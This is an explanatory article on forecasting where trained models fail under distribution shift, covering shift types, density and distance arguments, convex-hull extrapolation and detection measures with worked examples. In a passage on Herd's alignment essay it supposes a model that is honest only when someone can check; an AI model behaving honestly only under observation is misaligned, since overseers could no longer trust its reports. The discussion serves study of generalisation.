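# Predicting where a trained model will fail by comparing its training data with its deployment data

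## What does it mean for deployment data to differ from training data?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has adjusted so that its outputs fit a large collection of examples. An image classifier, for instance, learns from photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "dog", then assigns those labels to new photographs. Developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same collection, then use it on data from a different setting, such as another hospital, season or group of customers. Accuracy on the new data can be far lower than in the test, and is occasionally higher. Researchers have tried to predict this change, before anyone labels the new data, by measuring how that data differs from the training data.

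### Two distributions, two errors

The symbol x stands for an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and y stands for its correct answer, such as "cat" or "repaid". The *training distribution*, P, is the probability distribution over pairs (x, y) from which the training examples came. The *deployment distribution*, Q, is the distribution of inputs and their correct answers when the model is in use. *Distribution shift* means any difference between P and Q.

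A model f has one error under each distribution. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define both as average losses:

R(f; P) = average of ℓ(y, f(x)) over pairs (x, y) from P

R(f; Q) = average of ℓ(y, f(x)) over pairs (x, y) from Q

The loss ℓ measures how bad the output f(x) is when the truth is y. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the error is the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is one minus the error. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the deployment error as R(f; Q) = R(f; P) + Δ, where Δ is the change in error from moving from the training distribution P to the deployment distribution Q. Developers can estimate R(f; P) from *held-out data*, which are labelled examples from the training distribution that were not used in training, but they can't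 estimate Δ from held-out accuracy alone.

Suppose a developer tests an image classifier on 1,000 labelled held-out images, 900 taken by day and 100 by night. The classifier is right on 95% of the day images (855) and 70% of the night images (70), so its overall accuracy is 92.5%. A customer then installs it on cameras that take half their pictures at night. If its accuracy on each kind of image stays the same, its overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, the average of 95% and 70%. The ten-point drop comes entirely from the new mix of day and night images, and anyone who knew that mix could have predicted the drop by reweighting the held-out results. A change in the mix can also raise accuracy, which would be 95% on cameras that worked only by day.

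### Covariate, label and concept shift

The probability of a pair factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), where P(x) is how often an input occurs and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer for that input. It also factors as P(y) P(x | y), where P(y) is how common a class is and P(x | y) describes what inputs of that class look like. Researchers name the main kinds of shift according to which factor changes and which stays the same.

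*Covariate shift* means that the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the distribution of right answers for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. The day-and-night cameras are an example. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. It also describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but those differences would have been of little use for diagnosing real patients.

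*Label shift* means that the classes change in frequency while the inputs within each class look the same as before. For example, influenza causes much the same symptoms in January as in July, but more of the people in a waiting room have it in January. Label shift can change a model's overall accuracy even if its accuracy on each class stays the same. A test that is right about 99% of healthy people and 80% of sick people has an overall accuracy of 98.8% where 1% of people are sick, but 95.2% where 20% are sick. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that this effect can set off false alarms in monitoring systems that track only the overall error rate. Label shift can also change the best answer for a given patient. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that the same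 symptoms can point more strongly to a disease during a pandemic.

*Concept shift* means that the right answer for the same input changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. In medicine, the 2024 survey cites a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. Concept shift can happen without any change in the inputs, in which case comparing inputs will not detect it.

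The kind of shift to expect depends partly on the direction of causation. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests assuming covariate shift when the input causes the answer, and label shift when the answer causes the input. For example, a borrower's behaviour leads to repayment or default, while a disease causes the symptoms a doctor uses to diagnose it. The categories can overlap. If each input has exactly one right answer that never changes, a change in class frequencies is also a covariate shift.

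In practice, an evaluator has to work out which kind of shift has occurred. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose the recorded listening activity falls. People may really be listening less, with more of them about to cancel. Or a fault in the company's data pipeline may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros, while those users listen as much as before. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases. If people are listening less, this may be a plain covariate shift. The fault, however, causes a concept shift in the data that reaches the model, because a recorded zero no longer indicates the same risk of cancellation as before.

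### Support and embeddings

Some deployment inputs are rarer in training than in deployment, and others are missing from the training distribution entirely. The *support* of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. In Chen and Xia's formal definition, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it has positive probability. Night images made up a tenth of the held-out data above, so they lie within the support of the training distribution. Thermal images lie outside it if no training image could have come from a thermal camera.

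The distinction matters because the training data carries no information about the right answers outside its own support. Chen and Xia show that P(y | x) can take any value in a region where the training distribution P has zero probability, so concept shift, meaning a change in the right answer between training and deployment, is undefined there.

An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. The difference can be one of degree, such as a larger share of night images than in training, or of kind, such as a picture of an airplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) call the airplane example a semantic shift because it introduces a new class, for which the classifier has no correct label.

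Researchers often measure how far an input is from the training data using its *embedding*, a list of numbers by which a neural network represents the input. Raw pixels work poorly for this because nearly every pixel can change if a photographer moves the camera slightly between two pictures of the same dog. PathGen-CLIP, a model that classifies microscope images of tissue, turns each image into 512 numbers. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) uses those numbers to compare images from different hospitals.

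The definitions of P, Q and support apply whether x is the raw input or its embedding, but the choice can change whether an input counts as new. Training a network to separate certain classes doesn't require it to represent anything else, so a new kind of input can have an embedding close to those of familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats', and a standard distance score reached an AUROC of only 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar classes. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

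### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who compares training data with deployment data may want to know whether the data has shifted, which inputs the model will get wrong, or how far overall accuracy will fall. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others well.

Data shift is a difference between two sets of data, and it exists whether or not there is a model. Guan and Zhou tested PathGen-CLIP on tumour images from five hospitals. Three of the hospitals shared a type of scanner and served as the reference; each of the other two used a different one. On two common measures of shift, images from both of these hospitals differed from the reference about 25 times as much as random batches of reference images did. The model's AUROC for telling tumour from normal tissue fell by about 0.25 at one of them but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. On a third measure,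 the hospital where AUROC rose had the larger shift, around 270 times the ordinary variation compared with 130.

Two hospitals are enough to show that a large shift can be harmless, but not how often that happens. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tests models that classify rows of a table on 14 datasets with a known shift. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points to a drop of 83.5. The paper counts a drop of more than about 4.8 points as harmful, which makes seven of the shifts harmful and seven benign. Several standard detectors flagged most of the harmful shifts but also most of the benign ones, so an alarm would have told an operator little about whether the model's accuracy had dropped harmfully.

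Predicting which inputs a model will get wrong requires judging each input separately. In the camera example, suppose that 500 of 1,000 deployment images were taken at night, and that the model misclassifies 150 of the night images and 25 of the day images. A rule that flags every night image would catch 150 of the 175 errors, but it would also flag 350 images that the model classified correctly and miss the 25 daytime errors. For this reason, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge a safety monitor by the wrong predictions it removes. In their experiments, a monitor could score very well at spotting unfamiliar inputs and still give a false impression of safety.

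Predicting how far overall accuracy will fall means estimating a single number. Even a correct forecast of 82.5% accuracy would not identify any of the misclassified images. A perfect ranking of images from riskiest to safest would not give the overall accuracy either, because it does not show where the errors stop.

### What the evaluator has, and what is missing

The evaluator, who makes the forecast, typically has the model, its training data or a sample of it, some labelled held-out data, and a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs. Some evaluators have less. Guan and Zhou point out that the original training set of a commercial medical product is usually unavailable, so they instead used data from hospitals where the model performed as expected. In such a case, the evaluator is comparing two sets of deployment data, and can detect a change since the reference period but not how far either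 set is from the training data.

The evaluator lacks labels for the deployment inputs. With enough of them, the evaluator could count the model's errors. Often the labels do not exist yet, because the answer becomes known only after the model makes its prediction. A lender finds out about a default months after it grants the loan, and a bank may confirm a fraud only when a customer complains or reverses the payment weeks later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval a "blind period" and notes that it can last for years in clinical settings. Other labels could be produced now but would cost too much, as when a pathologist would have to examine every slide again.

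Some labels never arrive. If a bank rejects an applicant, nobody will learn whether that person would have repaid. The bank then has labels only for the applicants it accepted, often on the advice of the model under evaluation. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) observes that this selection can look like a concept shift where there is none, because the observed outcomes no longer represent everyone with the same recorded features.

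Engineers who run deployed models commonly track changes in the inputs, although Leest and colleagues describe the correlation between those changes and actual losses in performance as weak. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls estimating accuracy ill-posed if the deployment distribution may differ from the training distribution in any way. Many different accuracies would then fit the same evidence, however much unlabelled data the evaluator has. The evaluator therefore has to assume that something has stayed the same, such as the right answer for each input or the look of each class, and the forecast is unreliable if that assumption is wrong.

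## Why should a model do better where its training data is dense?

Training fits a model to the right answers at its training examples. At any other input, the model is accurate only if its output and the right answer don't diverge much between the nearest training examples and that input. Where training data is dense, the nearest examples are closer, so there is less distance over which the two can diverge. This intuition has a simple proof, but the effect of density in the proof depends on the number of dimensions in which the data varies.

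### The neighbourhood argument

Suppose the right answer is a number, such as the price of a house. Let F(x) be the right answer at input x and f(x) the model's output. Suppose also that both functions are *Lipschitz*, meaning that neither can change faster than some fixed rate as the input moves. Let K_F and K_f be the Lipschitz constants of F and f, which are their maximum rates of change.

Now take a new input x whose nearest training example, x′, lies at distance r. The model has some error at x′, which developers can measure because they have the label. Between x′ and x, the model's output changes by at most K_f × r and the right answer by at most K_F × r. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so:

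error at x ≤ error at x′ + (K_f + K_F) × r

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses this reasoning to explain why the loss of neural networks falls in a regular way as their training sets grow. In its version, the model fits every training example exactly, so only the distance term remains.

For example, suppose house prices change by at most $4,000 per square metre of floor area, and a model's estimates by at most $5,000. If the model is off by $10,000 on a 100-square-metre house in its training data, it can be off by at most $37,000 on a 103-square-metre house and $190,000 on a 120-square-metre house. The estimate for the largest house may still be perfect, because the inequality limits errors close to the training data but doesn't imply that errors farther away are large.

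Classification needs a modified argument, because a label can't change gradually from "cat" to "dog". The model's margin is its score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class, so the model is correct whenever the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is m at x′ and can't change faster than a rate K. Then the model also classifies x correctly if x has the same right answer as x′ and r is less than m / K. Both conditions are more likely to hold when x and x′ are close. Near the border between two classes, though, the right answer can change within a short distance, so a model can make errors even where training data is dense. More data also can't remove errors where identical inputs have different answers, as when two borrowers have the same records and only one repays.

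The inequality is useful as a guarantee only if the rates are small. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep them small in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a rate below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary one. To match the ordinary model, the team had to relax its constraints until the guaranteed upper limit on the rate was 10^264, which is so large that the inequality allows almost any error at almost any distance.

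The true rate is probably far lower, because the calculation combines the worst case for every component of the network, and Newhouse and colleagues found that the model stayed far from those worst cases on real text. Ordinary transformers may have no finite rate, because self-attention, the component that combines information from different words, is not Lipschitz over all possible inputs. The neighbourhood argument therefore gives a reason to expect more errors far from the training data, but no usable limit on a language model's errors.

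### From density to distance

To bring in density, imagine a ball centred on x that grows until it holds the k nearest of the n training examples. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume V × r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (π in two dimensions, about 4.19 in three). Let p(x) be the training density at x. If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, the ball should hold a share of about p(x) × V × r^d of the training examples. *DMT-Dens* (2026), which presents a method for drawing maps of biological data, sets this share equal to k / n. Solving for the radius gives:

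r ≈ (k / (n × p(x) × V))^(1/d)

*Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse to estimate an unknown density from the volume that holds k points.

Lower density means a larger radius, and so a larger possible error. The size of the effect depends on d, because the radius varies inversely with the d-th root of the density.

| Dimensions (d) | Change in radius if density falls a hundredfold | Extra data needed to halve the radius |
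|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times | 4 times as much |
| 5 | 2.5 times | 32 times as much |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 1,024 times as much |
| 50 | 1.1 times | about 10^15 times as much |

In two dimensions, an input in a region where the training data is a hundredth as dense is ten times as far from its neighbours, and the distance term in the error bound is ten times as large. In 50 dimensions, the same fall in density increases both by only about 10%. Halving the distance to the neighbours in d dimensions takes 2^d times as much data, which soon becomes impossible as d grows.

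Training examples are also spread very thinly in high-dimensional space. If 10,000 of them are scattered evenly over a unit square, the nearest one to a typical input is about 0.006 away, roughly 1% of the average distance between two random points in the square. If they are scattered over a 50-dimensional unit cube instead, the formula puts the nearest one about 1.5 away, while two random points are on average about 2.9 apart. The real distance to the nearest example is larger still, because much of the ball of that radius around the input lies outside the cube, where there is no data. The nearest example is therefore not much nearer than any other.

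The neighbourhood argument implies that images would be very hard to learn from if they filled a space with one dimension per pixel value. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that if the right answer is only known to be Lipschitz, test error falls as slowly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. Deep networks still learn from images with thousands of pixel values, possibly because real data has a low *intrinsic dimension*, the smallest number of variables needed to describe it. Points along a line in three-dimensional space have an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number locates each point. Photographs likewise make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels.

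If the data lies on such a surface, d in the formulas is the surface's dimension, and density is the amount of data per unit of the surface's volume. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) illustrates how d affects error by cutting a d-dimensional cube into N small cells and approximating a Lipschitz function by a constant in each. The cells shrink as N grows, and the squared error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2/d). For real networks, the paper predicts a faster rate, N^(−4/d). Bahri and colleagues tested the equivalent prediction for the amount of data by training small networks to imitate another network on inputs with two to nine dimensions, and loss fell at about the predicted rate. The relationship with intrinsic dimension was less clear for image classifiers on standard datasets.

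Language models also appear to compress their inputs. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found that the internal representations of the models it tested typically had intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 38, although each consisted of 768 to 4,096 numbers. The exact dimension still matters, because a hundredfold fall in density multiplies the radius by 2.5 in 5 dimensions but by only 1.13 in 38. The estimates also depend on what researchers choose to measure. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) points out that they have to make this choice because a language model gives a representation to every token (a word or part of a word), whereas an image classifier gives each image one per layer.

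Low dimension isn't enough by itself, because rates of change still matter. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) derives an error bound that depends on both the dimension of a network's embeddings and its Lipschitz constant. A network could map its inputs into few dimensions and still gain little if its output changed very steeply between neighbouring points.

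### Inside or outside the training data?

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the *convex hull* of the training data. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If they are right, models that perform very well are working outside the hull (extrapolating) nearly all the time. This challenges the common view that neural networks do well inside the hull (interpolation) and badly outside it.

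They start from a 1988 theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls within the hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2) / d, and 0 if N is below that. The threshold is about 1,100 points for 30 dimensions, 670,000 for 50 and 11 trillion for 100. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had made a similar observation a year earlier, explaining that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary.

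Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in embeddings. They used ResNet18, an image classifier that represents each image by 512 numbers, and kept a few of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell within the hull of a million training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that classifying images requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space.

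This result holds even when the data has a low intrinsic dimension. In one experiment, Balestriero and colleagues sampled points along a one-dimensional curve that bent through many dimensions. The amount of data needed for the hull to contain new points still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through. Whether a new point falls inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, however simple the curve within it.

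A model can be accurate even on points outside the convex hull of its training data. For example, if 1,000 training examples are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, their hull is a polygon with 1,000 sides, and every new point on the circle lies outside it unless it coincides with a training example. Yet every new point is within about 0.003 of an example, so by the neighbourhood argument a smooth model that fits the examples should do well on all the new points.

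Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, answered the 2021 paper by looking for a low-dimensional space that could describe a network's activity. He trained classifiers on handwritten digits and on small photographs, then recorded the 128 numbers in the last layer before the decision. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed those numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and reconstructed the original 128 from them. With eight numbers, and sometimes with four, the classifier worked about as well from the reconstruction as from the original. In spaces of this size, nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training set.

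This reply depends on the choice of coordinates. An autoencoder can straighten a curved surface, and points outside the hull in the original space can fall inside it in the new one. Balestriero and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with eight other methods of reducing dimension. When they applied these methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, the two-dimensional pictures lost that property. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, since most predictions are close to interpolation along the surface of the data and also lie outside its convex hull.

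A second finding in Bonnasse-Gahot's paper is more useful for predicting errors. In the 16-dimensional space, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training example. Distance was the better predictor of whether the classifier was right. Images inside the hull but far from any example were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly. Hull membership had no reliable effect across the datasets and networks. The link with distance was stronger in better models, and it did not hold for some distance measures in the networks that performed poorly on photographs.

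The two papers therefore agree that, in practice, hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy. It is nearly useless for forecasting in a high-dimensional space, because almost every input falls outside the hull, including held-out examples that the model gets right. Inputs still vary in their distance from the training data. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) gives hull membership more weight, but adds that predictions are generally more accurate near an existing data point in a densely sampled region.

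### A bound based on density

The neighbourhood argument uses density only to work out distance. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, derive a statistical bound on error that includes density directly. The fewer training examples there are in a region, the less evidence developers have about how often the model is right there, and the further its true error rate could exceed its error rate on those examples.

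The theory covers networks built from ReLUs, units that are "on" when they pass on a positive number and "off" when they replace a negative one with zero. Inputs that produce the same on-off pattern form a region, and within a region the network is a single linear function. Ideally, a developer would estimate the error in each region from the training examples inside it, but in deep networks the vast majority of test inputs fall in regions that contain no training examples.

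Ji and colleagues therefore count examples in other regions too, giving more weight to those whose on-off patterns are more similar. The density of a region, written here as ρ, is its share of the total weight. For N training examples, and with a probability above 1 − δ:

expected error ≤ observed error + (1 / ρ) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

Both errors are weighted averages that include neighbouring regions. Halving the density doubles the last term, whatever the number of dimensions.

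The bound is too loose to guarantee any particular accuracy. With the 42,500 training images used in the experiments and δ = 0.001, the last term equals about 0.0095 / ρ. In every region that holds less than 0.95% of the total weight, this term exceeds 1, so the bound places no limit on the error rate. At most 105 regions can hold more than that. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this and use the bound only to rank inputs from least to most risky. They also chose the δ and weighting that best separated right from wrong predictions on labelled validation images, so the ranking depends partly on tuning as well as on the theorem.

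They tested it on two common image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, trained on small photographs from CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which have 10 and 100 classes. On ordinary test images, the AUROC for picking out misclassified ones was between 0.83 and 0.91. Discarding the riskiest images raised accuracy from 70–73% to 90–92% for CIFAR100, and from 91–92% to 98–99% for CIFAR10. The accuracies after discarding are averages over many cut-offs, some of which discard most of the images.

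The model's own uncertainty did about as well as the density bound. Ji and colleagues compared their bound with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes. Entropy was slightly better at finding misclassified test images. Its AUROC averaged 0.002 below the best method in each setting, while the density bound's averaged 0.006 below. The density bound was better at recognising images from a different dataset, averaging 0.007 below the best method, compared with 0.025 for entropy. These results support the idea that errors are more common where training data is sparse, but for familiar kinds of images, density added little to the information in the model's output.

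The ranking could also mislead on classes absent from the training data. When Ji and colleagues gave a CIFAR10 classifier images from CIFAR100, the ranking tended to rate new mammals and vehicles as safer than other new classes because they resembled the mammals and vehicles in the training data. They were no safer, since every prediction on a new class is wrong, as it was for the dogs that Li and colleagues showed to a network trained on cats.

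### Edges, lakes, bays and open sea

Distance and density each describe an input by one number, but inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways. In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026), an essay on how to train AI systems so that their ethical judgments hold up in new situations, Seth Herd considers the usual division into in-distribution and out-of-distribution too broad. He pictures the training data as an island and illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks.

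A new fork of a familiar design, seen from angles that occur in training, is near the edge of the island, where Herd also places most evaluations of AI models. If the training set contains forks with three tines and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, with training data on most sides but none close by on an important dimension. If the training forks have three to five tines, a fork with two or six is in a bay. It resembles the training data in material, shape and viewing angle, but its number of tines is outside the training range. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a transparent table against the light, is far out to sea because it is new in several ways at once. Herd compares this to training an AI system as a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour will carry over to running the world.

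The neighbourhood argument applies equally to the lake and the bay, since a four-tined fork (in the lake) and a six-tined fork (in the bay) are each one tine away from the nearest training example. But Herd expects more errors in the bay. A network that has learned that tines and a handle make a fork will classify a four-tined fork correctly, but he thinks networks are quite likely to get two or six tines wrong. Part of the reason is that people may doubt whether a two-tined object is a fork, so the right answer may change along with the input.

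The lake lies inside the convex hull of the training data, and the bay lies outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot's results give some reason to doubt that this difference matters much, at least for simple image classifiers, because hull membership had no reliable effect there once he accounted for distance. Herd calls the analogy between vision and ethical judgment loose. The map is most useful as a reminder to ask which features of an input are new, because an average over many familiar features can hide one unfamiliar feature that determines the answer. Some models also extrapolate correctly far from their data, when they have learned a rule that still holds there.

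### Which dimensions does text have?

It is easy to list dimensions for forks, such as the number of tines or the angle of view, but one reader of Herd's essay objected that nobody knows how to do this for text. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, and tokens, unlike numbers, have no natural order. The reader had asked researchers for a couple of years how to describe the shape of the training distribution and had not found a good way. Measuring how much a text surprises the model seemed circular to the reader, since unfamiliar inputs are by definition the ones that surprise it. The reader could think of clear examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but did not know what Herd meant by broadening training on "the relevant dimensions".

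According to the same comment, covering even a slightly larger region in so many dimensions would cut the density by many orders of magnitude, or require that much more data. Widening a region by 10% in every direction multiplies its volume by 1.1^d, where d is the number of dimensions. That factor is about 10^32 for the 768 numbers in a small language model's representation, but between 1.6 and 37 for intrinsic dimensions of 5 to 38. In either case, if the same amount of data spreads out to fill the larger region, the distance between neighbouring examples grows by only 10%. An enormous fall in density can therefore mean a small rise in the error bound, provided that the new region is as smooth as the old one.

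Herd replied that he did not know the dimensions either, and doubted that anyone did. He had in mind very abstract ones, such as harmlessness or following instructions, and thought language models clearly have internal features corresponding to such ideas. Which features a model has would depend on its training, in complicated but probably systematic ways. In his example, a model might represent honesty in general, or it might separately represent honesty when someone can check. Training that rewards honest answers could strengthen only the narrower feature. Two situations that seem similar to the developers would then be far apart for the model, and dense training data in one would be little help in predicting its behaviour in the other.

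*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) states a version of the density argument that does not require choosing any dimensions, as part of a theorem about when two language models behave alike. Suppose that no prompt is more than κ times as common in deployment as in training. Let ε be the model's excess loss on the training distribution, meaning how much worse it predicts responses there than a perfect model would. Then, on deployment prompts, the average gap between the model's response probabilities and those it should have learned is at most √(κε/2), on a scale from 0 to 1.

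If ε is 0.0002, for example, the limit is 0.01 when the two distributions of prompts are identical. It rises to 0.1 if some prompts are a hundred times as common in deployment as in training, and at 10,000 times it reaches 1 and no longer constrains the result. For prompts outside the support of the training distribution, κ is infinite and there is no limit. The argument requires the ratio of the two densities, but no notion of distance or assumption of smoothness. Qiao and colleagues could not observe that ratio for the 32 models they compared, and estimating it from samples of text requires first deciding how to represent the text.

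## How are density and distance to the training data measured?

Three common methods measure how close a new input is to the training data: estimating the density of the data around it, finding its distance to the nearest examples, and finding its distance to the centre of the data. Each involves a setting or assumption that can reverse the result, and all three depend on how inputs are represented as numbers.

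### Three measures on eight points

Suppose a training set has eight points in two dimensions. Four form a square at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and the other four form a square to its right, at (10, 0), (12, 0), (10, 2) and (12, 2). One new input is at (1, 1), the centre of the left square, and a second is at (6, 1), midway between the squares. A useful measure should show that the second input is less familiar.

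A *kernel density estimate* puts a small bump over each training example and adds up the bumps. With Gaussian bumps, n examples and d dimensions, the estimated density at x is:

p(x) = (1/n) × sum over examples xᵢ of (2πh²)^(−d/2) × exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Here ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance to an example, and h, the bandwidth, is the width of the bumps. With h = 1, the estimate is 0.029 at the centre of the left square and 0.000016 in the gap, about 1,800 times lower. With h = 5, bumps from both squares extend into the gap, and the estimate is slightly higher there than at the centre of the square. With h = 0.2, the bumps are so narrow that the estimate is near zero even at the centre of the square. Statisticians often choose the bandwidth that gives held-out examples the highest density. The choice matters more in higher dimensions, because doubling h divides the height of every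 bump by 2^d, which is about 10^154 for an embedding of 512 numbers.

*Nearest-neighbour distance* requires no bandwidth. The closest example is 1.41 away from the centre of the left square and 4.12 away from the gap. Developers often use the distance to the k-th closest example instead, so that a single stray example has less influence. This can fail when k is larger than the number of examples in a cluster. With k = 5, the gap is ranked as closer to the training data than the centre of the left square, because the fifth-closest example to the gap is 6.08 away, while the fifth-closest to the centre is in the other square, 9.06 away.

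*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input is from the mean of the data, μ, relative to how much the data varies in that direction:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. In this example the dimensions are uncorrelated, so the formula just divides each difference by the standard deviation in that dimension. The variance is 26 horizontally and 1 vertically. The mean, (6, 1), is the same point as the input in the gap, so that input has a distance of 0. The centre of the left square has a distance of 0.98, and the training example at (0, 0) has a distance of 1.54. The measure treats the data as a single Gaussian cloud, densest at its mean, but here there is no data at the mean.

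The usual remedy is to give each class its own mean and take the distance to the nearest one. If the two squares are different classes, the gap is at distance 5 from the nearest mean, and the centre of the left square is at distance 0 from its own mean. This works only if each class forms one cluster. If both squares belonged to the same class, such as pictures of cats by day and by night, the gap would again look most familiar.

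| Measure | Centre of left square | Gap | Rates the gap as less familiar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, h = 1 | 0.029 | 0.000016 | Yes |
| Kernel density, h = 5 | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | No |
| Distance to closest example | 1.41 | 4.12 | Yes |
| Distance to fifth-closest example | 9.06 | 6.08 | No |
| Mahalanobis, one mean | 0.98 | 0 | No |
| Mahalanobis, one mean per square | 0 | 5 | Yes |

Neither nearest-neighbour distance nor Mahalanobis distance is always better on real data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) compared them at recognising images from four unfamiliar datasets. For classifiers trained on CIFAR100, nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 0.83 and Mahalanobis distance 0.68; for CIFAR10, the averages were 0.93 and 0.90. But in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), which tests mostly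 models that read text and scanned documents, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better in most settings. Mahalanobis distance also takes less storage, since it requires only the means and the covariance matrix, while nearest-neighbour distance requires an embedding of every training example.

### Choosing the space

Distances can be computed from the raw inputs, from a layer of the model under evaluation, or from a separate embedding model. Raw inputs can work for a table with a few meaningful columns, but rarely for images. The model's own layers are useful because they reflect differences the model uses. A separate embedding model can capture differences that the evaluated model ignores, including some that don't affect its accuracy.

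Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used a separate model, CLIP, to sort unfamiliar image datasets into near, middle and far groups. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so it represents many things that a classifier with ten classes does not need to represent. Three versions of CLIP ranked the datasets similarly on three of the four distance measures, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The fourth measure, which compared images with written class names, gave unstable results.

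Developers who take embeddings from the evaluated model usually use the last layer before the decision. This layer can discard information that doesn't help separate the known classes, which is why the earlier network placed dogs among its cats. In well-trained classifiers, the embeddings of each class can shrink towards a single point, a pattern called *neural collapse*. An input whose embedding falls between these points is easy to detect, but distance can't reveal a new kind of input if its embedding falls on one of them. Earlier layers may retain more detail, and the next section describes layer-by-layer results for models that read code.

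Collapse therefore has a mixed effect on detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class centres and boundaries worked better in more collapsed networks, while other scores worked better in less collapsed ones. They used eight measurements of collapse to predict which scores would suit a new network, without giving the predictor any unfamiliar data for that network. When they trained the predictor on one type of network and applied it to another, its shortlist of scores reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55–80%, compared with always using the strongest single score.

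Developers must also decide whether to rescale the space. *Whitening* rescales data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Mahalanobis distance is the same as ordinary distance after whitening. Whitening helps when the units are arbitrary. Without it, for example, a difference of 20 square metres between two houses would outweigh a difference of two bedrooms only because 20 is a bigger number.

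Whitening can also hide a real difference. In the toy example, it divides horizontal distances by 5.1 and leaves vertical distances unchanged. The gap is 2.9 times as far from its closest example as the centre of the left square is from its own before whitening, but only 1.25 times as far afterwards.

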